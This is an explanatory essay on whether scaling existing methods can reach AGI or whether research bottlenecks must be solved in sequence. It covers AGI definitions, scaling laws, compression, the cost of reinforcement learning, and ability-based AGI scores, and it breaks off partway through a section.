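# Will scaling alone reach AGI, or must research bottlenecks be removed in sequence?

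## What AGI, scaling and research bottlenecks mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a so far hypothetical AI system that matches people across the full range of cognitive abilities. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, the term spread from about 2007, when the researcher Ben Goertzel used it to contrast with "narrow" AI, which does one kind of task, such as playing chess. Some people now apply the term to current systems. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist, thought in September 2026 that this was premature, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026).

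Forecasters disagree about whether larger versions of today's systems will be enough to reach AGI, or whether researchers will first have to solve problems that size does not solve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, calls this "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". Forecasters disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the words "AGI" and "scaling" differently. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how models are made.

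### How developers build and run a model

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its training data consist mostly of text and code, cut into short pieces called tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

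The first stage is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token; the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the token which actually came next would have had a higher probability. This repeats across the whole body of data. Developers track the result with the pretraining loss, the average error on text that the model has not seen:

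loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given all the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 (in natural logarithms), and a perfect predictor would have zero loss. The loss is also called log-perplexity. On OpenAI's own test data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

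Good prediction and good compression are mathematically equivalent, because a token takes fewer bits to store when the model gives it a higher probability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) therefore describes pretraining as training a "compressor". Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that this simple process produces the intelligence and that the various other methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" it.

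Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining, chiefly reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model grades the attempt, and training makes highly graded behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that this stage teaches the model to solve science problems, write code, and be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training.

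Test-time compute is computation a model uses while working on a problem, for example to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It also does not change the loss, according to overfeed.news, which cites OpenAI's post. Sources do not always draw the boundary between the stages in the same place. The second International AI Safety Report, excerpted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), found that improvements increasingly come from "post-training" techniques, including letting a model use more computing power.

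Finally, the harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and runs its tools. It can affect performance as much as a new model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games when it could carry forward only notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its reasoning between moves.

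### Four definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on a system's output, regardless of how the system learned or whether it thinks like a person. As Sarma and colleagues point out, it also leaves open which tasks qualify and how much "most" is.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, defines AGI by abilities instead of jobs. An AI qualifies once it equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper splits a standard psychological model of human cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and weights them equally, so brilliance at mathematics cannot make up for having no memory.

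ARC Prize, an organisation that builds puzzle and game benchmarks, defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do. Its current benchmark measures efficiency by how many actions a player needs in a game it has never seen, compared with the median person who completed the same level, and does not count money or electricity.

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes Legg's scale for AGI. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the entire range of human cognition, including feats such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Legg also proposes a test in which a system must pass all the typical tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must fail to find a weak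 point after months of searching.

Marcus argues in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that minimal AGI is too low a standard. He objects that requiring only typical human performance "dramatically moves the goal posts" from the standard he and Legg had discussed publicly a year earlier. Legg's colleagues sometimes use a higher standard too. Constantin reports that the launch essay of the DeepMind Institute, of which Legg is a director, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That is closer to full AGI. A claim that "DeepMind expects AGI soon" could therefore refer to either standard.

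The same system can count as AGI under some definitions but not others. Suppose a company trains a system on millions of simulated working days in each of several hundred occupations. The finished system outperforms people at most paid work, but it forgets what it learned on the job when each session ends.

| Definition | Does the system qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work | Yes | It does most paid work better than people do |
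| Well-educated adult | No | It lacks one of the ten abilities, long-term memory storage |
| Any skill, as efficiently as a person | No | It needed millions of days of practice where a person needs months or years |
| Minimal AGI | No | Testers would soon notice that it cannot remember yesterday |

Real systems can be lopsided in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC Prize's games. ARC Prize still does not call it AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals.

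The definition of AGI affects how many research problems seem to stand in the way. Somebody who uses OpenAI's definition can treat the missing memory as a minor problem that enough advance training will get around, but under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a system without that memory is not AGI. Sarma and colleagues find that people who share definitions, data and even employers still disagree substantially, so agreeing on a definition would not end the argument.

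### Three readings of "scaling alone"

Scaling means increasing the quantities in a known training recipe. "Scaling alone" is the claim that this is enough to reach AGI, without any new method. The meaning of the claim depends on what counts as part of the recipe.

On the strict reading of scaling, developers keep the same pretraining recipe and increase parameters, data and compute. The broad reading also includes scaling up reinforcement learning and test-time compute. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) uses roughly this broad reading and names four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent scaffolding (the harness). The loose reading includes any method that trains neural networks on data, even with new architectures.

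Reasoning models make the difference concrete. These are language models that developers have trained, by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering; OpenAI's o1 and o3 were early examples. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the data in Kaplan's post, gives the loss of several OpenAI models next to their score on AECI, Anthropic's index of general capability:

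| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 used a larger pretraining run than GPT-4o, reached a lower loss and scored 10 points higher. The two reasoning models gained 15.5 and 22 points with almost no change in loss. The table shows that large gains came from something other than better pretraining, but it does not measure exactly how much reinforcement learning contributed, because it covers only four models and they differ in more than one way.

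This counts against the strict reading. Someone who believed in 2023 that AGI required only a bigger GPT-4 would not have predicted that the larger gain would come from a different kind of training. On the loose reading, the same models are a success for scaling, since o1 is still a neural network trained on data. The broad reading is harder to apply. Once o1 existed, developers could scale it in the ordinary sense by increasing the amount of reinforcement learning and the length of the reasoning, but somebody first had to discover how to make long reasoning improve results. Whether o1 supports the broad claim therefore depends on when one fixes the recipe, and a fair test would fix it on the day of the forecast.

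Some of the dispute is thus about wording. The supporters of scaling whom Sarma and colleagues describe expect tool use, step-by-step reasoning, synthetic data and "incremental architectural improvements along the way", so they do not hold the strict view. Their nearest opponents think deep learning is a sound foundation that needs better architectures on top. Under the loose reading, those opponents believe in scaling too. The loose claim is also close to unfalsifiable, because almost any discovery that AI researchers are now likely to make would confirm it. The factual question that remains is how many more discoveries as big as o1 are needed to reach AGI, and how hard they are to make.

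### What counts as a research bottleneck

A research bottleneck is a missing ability or method that holds the whole system back and that more of the same inputs would not supply in reasonable time. A weakness is not a bottleneck if strengths elsewhere can make up for it. A missing ability is not a bottleneck if it appears with the next tenfold increase in compute, even if its absence looked striking beforehand. The definition includes a time limit because a blind search with unlimited compute might find nearly anything, but a method that would take a thousand years of the world's chip production to find that way is effectively missing.

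An engineering task is different because people already know the method and have to carry it out. The work may be slow and expensive, but adding staff and money usually helps. When chips or power are scarce, the developer knows the method and the amount needed but cannot get enough.

It can be hard to tell which of these a given problem is. Todd noted early in 2026 that models could not learn from experience beyond their context, the stretch of text a model can take into account at once, which then held roughly a week of work. If a context fifty times longer would fix this, scaling can solve the problem. If that would work but needs more memory chips than factories can make, the problem is a shortage. If a harness that keeps good notes is enough, the problem is engineering. If the model has to change its own parameters as it works, without damaging what it has already learned, the problem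 is a research bottleneck, because nobody has a dependable way to do that. Todd doubts the popular view that models already have the raw intelligence and lack only the scaffolding, because some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill.

Chips also affect research itself, which blurs the line further. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

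software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Researchers come up with ideas and use compute to test them. If a laboratory doubles its research compute and keeps the same staff, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37. A chip shortage can therefore prolong a research bottleneck, but it is a separate problem. A gap is a research bottleneck if plentiful chips would not close it without a new idea.

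Whether the bottlenecks must be removed in sequence also affects how long the work takes. Three problems that take two years each will take six years if each solution depends on the one before it, but only two if separate teams can work on them at once. Someone can believe in bottlenecks and still expect AGI soon if they think the breakthroughs will come quickly, though *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as incongruous that Hassabis speaks of missing breakthroughs and still expects AGI within a few years. The post's stronger point is that Hassabis seems unsure of the full list, since it is difficult to predict when problems that nobody has yet identified will be solved.

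### The question

The question is whether developers can get from today's systems to AGI by scaling up existing methods, or whether they must first find new ones, perhaps one after another. The word "safe" adds a further condition. OpenAI's charter refers to building "safe and beneficial AGI", and OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says powerful systems must be "aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". A system could meet all four definitions above and fail this condition. If control does not improve as models grow, the lack of a method for controlling them is a bottleneck for safe AGI, even if nothing holds back AGI itself. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* more hopefully suggests that safety and capability are "correlated in many ways" and that the most capable models are the best ones for safety research. If so, some of the safety problem may become easier with scale.

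## The case that scale will close the remaining gaps

People who expect scale to be enough start from measurements showing that pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve when developers increase parameters, data and compute together. Developers can estimate much of that curve in advance by training small models. People who hold this view then argue that falling loss will lead to general intelligence.

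### Scaling laws

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss follows a power law. Multiplying one input by a fixed factor always lowers the loss by the same proportion, as long as the other inputs are plentiful. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute, allocated efficiently, cuts it by about 11%. The curves showed no sign of flattening at the largest scales tested, though the team noted that they must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

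"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that a network's design mattered far less than its size. Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on performance. If so, a laboratory that wants better models should mostly build bigger ones. The results also implied that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data.

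Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revised that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to be. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. The improvement came from correcting the training recipe without adding compute, so even the history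 of scaling laws provides some evidence against the strict reading.

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss (in natural logarithms), N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because nobody can fully predict text. A/N^a is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B/D^b is the penalty for limited training data. A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla they give:

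L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

If a developer has ten times the compute and splits it evenly, N and D each grow by √10, or about 3.16:

L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

Ten times the compute therefore lowers the total loss by about 4%. The part above E, which is the part that scale can remove, shrinks by 29%.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later showed that these constants fit the data poorly. They recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure in Hoffmann's paper and repeated the fit, which gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The original optimiser had stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's lead co-authors confirmed, and Hoffmann's paper had rounded its constants too coarsely. The new constants imply that a developer should use about 20 tokens per parameter,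 which matches how Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, whereas the old ones imply about 70.

The table applies both sets of constants to larger models, with parameters and data growing equally.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, re-fitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
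| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 1.86 |

Each tenfold increase in scale lowers the loss by less than the one before. The two fits also give different estimates of how much further the loss can fall. Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above the floor on the original constants, but only 0.16 above it on the new ones. Nobody can measure the floor directly, so any estimate of what scale can still gain depends heavily on an extrapolated number.

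The formula is more reliable for dividing a compute budget than for forecasting loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the formula's advice on dividing the budget is stable because the exponents a and b come out nearly equal, which keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant at any budget. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that when the formula was fitted to smaller runs, its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in compute widened.

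Smooth scaling so far has also depended on conditions that may not last. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares training to a telescope, which needs little internal noise and a real image to capture. Scaling similarly needs a training objective that keeps rewarding better approximations of the data, and data with almost endless but learnable complexity. If the data were too simple, a model would learn them completely, and a larger one would do no better.

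### From falling loss to general intelligence

A year before the first of these papers, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) and concluded that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, "by a large margin". Computation keeps getting cheaper, and vastly more of it becomes available in slightly longer than a typical research project takes. General methods then overtake hand-crafted ones, as in computer chess, where programs built around deep search came to beat programs built around grandmasters' advice. Most researchers work as if the available computation were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system.

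Sutton's lesson supports only the loose reading of "scaling alone". It is advice about which kinds of methods to favor and does not identify one that would be enough to reach AGI. A completely new learning algorithm would fit the lesson if it made good use of more compute, but somebody would still have to discover it. The lesson also relies on computation getting cheaper. But laboratories have also been spending more on computation, and their budgets can stop growing even while chips continue to improve.

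The essayist Gwern Branwen made a much stronger claim after OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020. Gwern's scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. A small network with little data relies on superficial patterns and memorised fragments. If the problems are hard and varied enough, those shortcuts stop working, and the network has to learn what produces the data.

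For example, a model would have to be enormous to memorise the products of all 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, but could be far smaller if it learned to multiply. If the training text contains enough of these multiplication problems, a model that keeps improving its predictions should at some point learn to multiply, even though nobody set out to teach it. Gwern expects the same to hold for reasoning in general. Gwern's view is the closest of these to the strict reading, since the only discovery it requires is a suitable architecture, which Gwern thinks researchers already have.

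Pachocki's compressor argument of November 2026 has the same structure. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) quantifies the equivalence of prediction and compression. If a model gives a token probability p, an encoder that uses the model can store the token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with probability one half takes one bit, and one with probability 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Arithmetic coding gets within a couple of bits of the theoretical total for a long text. In these units, Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 is 2.79 bits per token, and ten times the compute lowers it to 2.69. To save that tenth of a bit, the larger model has to find regularities that the smaller one missed.

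*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) proves a formal link between prediction and compression. From any next-token predictor one can construct a compressor that preserves the order of its inputs, and from any such compressor one can construct a predictor, with almost the same error. The theorem does not cover the step from compression to intelligence, for which the evidence is experimental. Pass cites Huang and colleagues, who found that the models that compress best also tend to score best on tests of knowledge and reasoning. This is good evidence that the two have risen together so far, but weaker evidence that they will continue to do so all the way to AGI.

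Pachocki does not hold the strict reading either. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki's post says that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, which implies that the present recipe is not finished. In Pachocki's view, the goal of training remains to compress a very large body of data, but the methods can change. This version of the loose reading is more testable than most because the new methods should improve a specific number.

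### Does a lower loss bring the abilities that matter?

Pachocki links abilities to particular loss values. A model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70. These values are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94, because OpenAI measured them on its own code. OpenAI also learned what a model at 0.76 could do only after building one, which is a weakness in the argument. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

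The reason is that the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with the ability in question. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a correct deduction, and a model learns to make it. The model's probability for the correct token rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by 4.5, but the average falls by only 0.0045. A major new ability can therefore reduce the loss by far less than the 0.07 that Chinchilla's successor would gain from ten times the compute. The loss can also fall by much more than this because the model has learned many minor facts.

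This could be serious for AGI, because the abilities that people have and models lack may affect only the last part of the loss above E, which is too small for ordinary test data to detect. In that case, the scaling formula would hold perfectly, but no affordable amount of compute would reach AGI. With Hoffmann's original constants, a model trained with a thousand times Chinchilla's compute would still have more than a third of Chinchilla's loss above E.

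Supporters of scale can reply that broad ability has followed loss quite closely. Researchers have fitted power laws that predict a model's average error across many tasks from its loss, using experiments with 20 times less compute than the runs they were predicting. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that loss measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks, but calls it "fascinating" how well it correlates with perceived real-world performance. A sceptical essay from the GPT-3 era, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. The mathematics results are hard to reconcile with that prediction, though reasoning training also contributed to them.

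Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to separate the effect of pretraining loss from that of other advances. It covers 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula using the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. But models with the same pretraining loss still improved by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models overall. Loss therefore predicts general ability well only in combination with release date, because later models benefited from better post-training and other advances. Ivanov points out that an arbitrarily capable model could in principle have infinite loss on ordinary text, for example if it never produced the letter Z.

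The objection does not refute the modest form of the case. Lower loss has brought greater general ability, and it is reasonable to expect further reductions to bring more. But supporters of scale cannot yet say how low the loss must be to reach AGI, so they cannot say how much compute it would take.

### McGrew's three ideas

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, thinks pretraining needed one addition, reasoning, and that researchers have now made it. In a 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he lists three fundamental ideas: language models built on transformers (the architecture behind nearly all current ones), scaled-up pretraining, and reasoning. Models also gradually learn to handle images and other media. He expects that people looking back from 2035 will add no other fundamental ideas to the list.

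McGrew also uses multiplication to explain why reasoning was necessary. A person can multiply two five-digit numbers only by working through the steps, but early models had to answer immediately. McGrew thinks pretraining alone was unlikely to fix this because people publish their conclusions but leave out most of the thinking behind them. The training data therefore contained very little of the process that models needed to learn, so they had to discover it through reinforcement learning. This is a good objection to Gwern's position from someone who otherwise believes in scale. A model can infer a process from its results only if the results contain enough evidence of it, and for long chains of human thought they may not.

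The claim that nothing fundamental is missing rests mainly on McGrew's experience at OpenAI. When GPT-3 was new, in 2020, the roadmap already seemed fairly clear to the people there. They planned to scale up pretraining for GPT-4, expected work on images to lead eventually to models that could operate a computer, and were beginning to experiment with test-time compute. In 2021 they started to develop reasoning in earnest. Most of what followed was the hard work of making these ideas succeed. Even an obvious improvement could take a long time. While training o1, the team knew the model should be able to use tools while reasoning, but they needed another six months to deliver this in o3.

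This is useful testimony from someone who was in a position to know, but people remember successful plans better than failed ones. One success also does not show that the next list will be complete. McGrew's claim is more cautious than the interview's title. McGrew says the three ideas are what one needs for "more and more intelligence", which may be AGI or something different.

McGrew holds the broad reading, since reasoning is part of the recipe, but this position partly overlaps with the loose one. McGrew said the main way to improve pretraining in 2025 was to improve architectures, for example so that models could use longer contexts. Whether the prediction for 2035 comes true will depend partly on how people classify such changes. If a new architecture gave models a lasting memory, McGrew could call it a refinement of the transformer, while someone who had named memory as a bottleneck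 would call it the missing breakthrough. McGrew does not expect a scaling law for deciding how a model should behave and giving it a suitable personality, which takes "a lot of human effort".

### Data, chips, power and money

Even if the scaling curves hold, developers may not be able to scale up far enough. McGrew regards diminishing returns as inherent, because each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying compute. A pretraining run also occupies a whole data centre for months, and a substantially larger run needs a larger data centre, which takes years to build.

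Training runs in 2026 used less compute than many people had assumed. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and some considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, noted that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. A run of 10²⁶ operations is about 170 times Chinchilla's. If a laboratory has reached the frontier with that much compute, it could still buy more. But the same figure weakens the idea that scale alone produced the recent gains. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025, according to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. That does not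 settle whether scale produced the gains either, since OpenAI plotted loss against dates and not, as Raschka would have liked, against compute.

Data may be harder to multiply than chips. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 18 trillion tokens to train a model with about 0.9 trillion parameters. A hundred times more compute would require about 180 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' whole collection of web pages, books, news and code held roughly 2.3 trillion, judging by the sampling shares they report, and they went through Wikipedia more than three times to train Chinchilla. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a smaller model is cheaper to run. Commercial developers therefore often train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

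A shortage of text need not stop progress, because developers have several ways around it, but each requires changing the training method somewhat rather than just adding more of the same data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by Bi and colleagues that models need fewer tokens per parameter when the data are of higher quality. Developers can also have models write new training text. For reinforcement learning, they build practice tasks, called environments, which do not depend on how much people have already written. Anthropic has thousands of them, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Developers have to build these environments well, though. According to the same report, Anthropic has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

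Funding and public consent became less certain in the autumn of 2026. On 3 November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Two days later, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5% (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026).

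Neither event shows that compute has stopped growing, since companies can build elsewhere and share prices can recover. But the case for scale assumes many more years of rising investment, and a company that needs ten times as much money for each step has to keep convincing investors and neighbours that the next step is worth it. These are shortages, not research bottlenecks, as the first section defines them. They could still determine whether scaling alone reaches AGI in practice. If AGI needs a thousand times more compute and there is only enough money for ten times more, somebody will have to find a more efficient method.

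### The cost of scaling reinforcement learning

The broad reading of scaling depends on models continuing to improve with more reinforcement learning and test-time compute. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning scales so poorly that developers had nearly run out of easy gains.

Ord used charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. On problems from a mathematics competition, 100 times more test-time compute raised a model's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute, which is twice as many factors of ten as test-time compute needed. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute, and earlier estimates suggest that the same gain would take about 1,000 times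 more test-time compute. Ord doubled the factors of ten again and calculated that matching one of these steps through reinforcement learning would take a million times more compute.

One reason is that a model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. It may write thousands of tokens and receive a single grade at the end, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction at every token. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

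The early gains nevertheless required little extra compute because developers had been using so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point. Ord calculated that a further improvement the size of a GPT generation would then require replacing each chip in xAI's data centre with five entire data centres, and using as much electricity as the world produces in five years.

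Developments since then have weakened part of the argument. Ord assumed that the growth of pretraining had stalled. That was a fair description of OpenAI at the time, as Mowshowitz notes little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But OpenAI's pretraining improved again from GPT-5.3 onward, so progress no longer depended on reinforcement learning alone. Ivanov's open models also kept improving at a fixed pretraining loss until at least July 2026. And Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ operations covers both reinforcement learning and pretraining. Even if the two had equal shares, ten times more reinforcement learning would bring such a run to 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is expensive but far less than the millionfold increase in Ord's example.

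Ord's estimate also assumes that the training method stays roughly the same as for o1 and o3. McGrew expected that reasoning algorithms could still improve a lot, but that progress would slow as researchers used up the easy improvements. An algorithm that gets ten times as much out of each operation has the same effect as ten times the compute. But this reply supports the loose reading more than the broad one, because it relies on researchers continuing to find better methods.

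Developers can also let models think for longer, which Ord regards as the main form of scaling that remains. In Ord's example from the first reasoning models, chains of reasoning became about 30 times longer. Developers pay for training once, but for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. A system that needed very long reasoning to match people might count as AGI under most of the definitions above and still be too expensive to do most people's work.

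## The case that bottlenecks must be removed one after another

Many forecasters accept that scaling will keep improving models but doubt that it will supply everything a general intelligence needs. They expect researchers to find whatever limits the best system, fix it, and then look for the next bottleneck.

### Ten abilities and one zero

*A Definition of AGI*, from October 2025, gives one of the most detailed accounts of what AI systems still lack. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on mental test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system with 100 points is an AGI.

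| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory (holding information in mind while using it) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage (keeping what one learns from experience) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recalling facts fluently and correctly) | 4 | 4 |
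| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled in two years, but both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. The test tasks are easy for people and include recalling the name of someone they met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet the way colleagues agreed earlier in the week.

Workarounds, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", can hide the gap from users. For example, a user can put all of a company's code into the model's context each time, so that the model seems to remember it. This takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. A model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up with a search tool, but this doesn't give it a lasting record of its own experience.

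Adding up the ten scores treats the abilities as interchangeable. A model with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that its "amnesia" would still severely limit it. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different formula, based on the generalised mean:

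M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as percentages. When p is 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more influence to low scores. As p approaches 0, M(p) approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%. GPT-5 falls from 58%, which was based on an earlier version of its scores, to 24%.

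The drop is so large because the geometric mean is zero whenever one score is zero, however good the other nine are. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, the ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%. A laboratory could raise the ordinary average by working on whichever ability was easiest to improve, but it would have to start with memory to raise the geometric mean.

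Neither formula is simply correct. Fourati has to replace zeros with a tiny positive number to get usable results, and the choice of that number affects the score. More importantly, other strengths could make up for a missing memory in some work, such as translating short documents, but not in running a project for a year.

Newer scores on this scale are hard to find. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, that AGI had arrived, but he did not specify a definition or test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

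*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival framework from Google DeepMind. It also has ten abilities, but it rates a system on each by the share of people the system outperforms, and does not combine the results into one number. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, because they care about what it can do, not how it does it. A model with an excellent automatic notebook might therefore pass their memory tests, while Hendrycks and colleagues might regard the notebook as another contortion.

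### How big an advance each gap needs

A low score does not show how hard the gap is to close. Adam Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, tried to estimate this with Laura Hiscott. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, sort advances into three grades:

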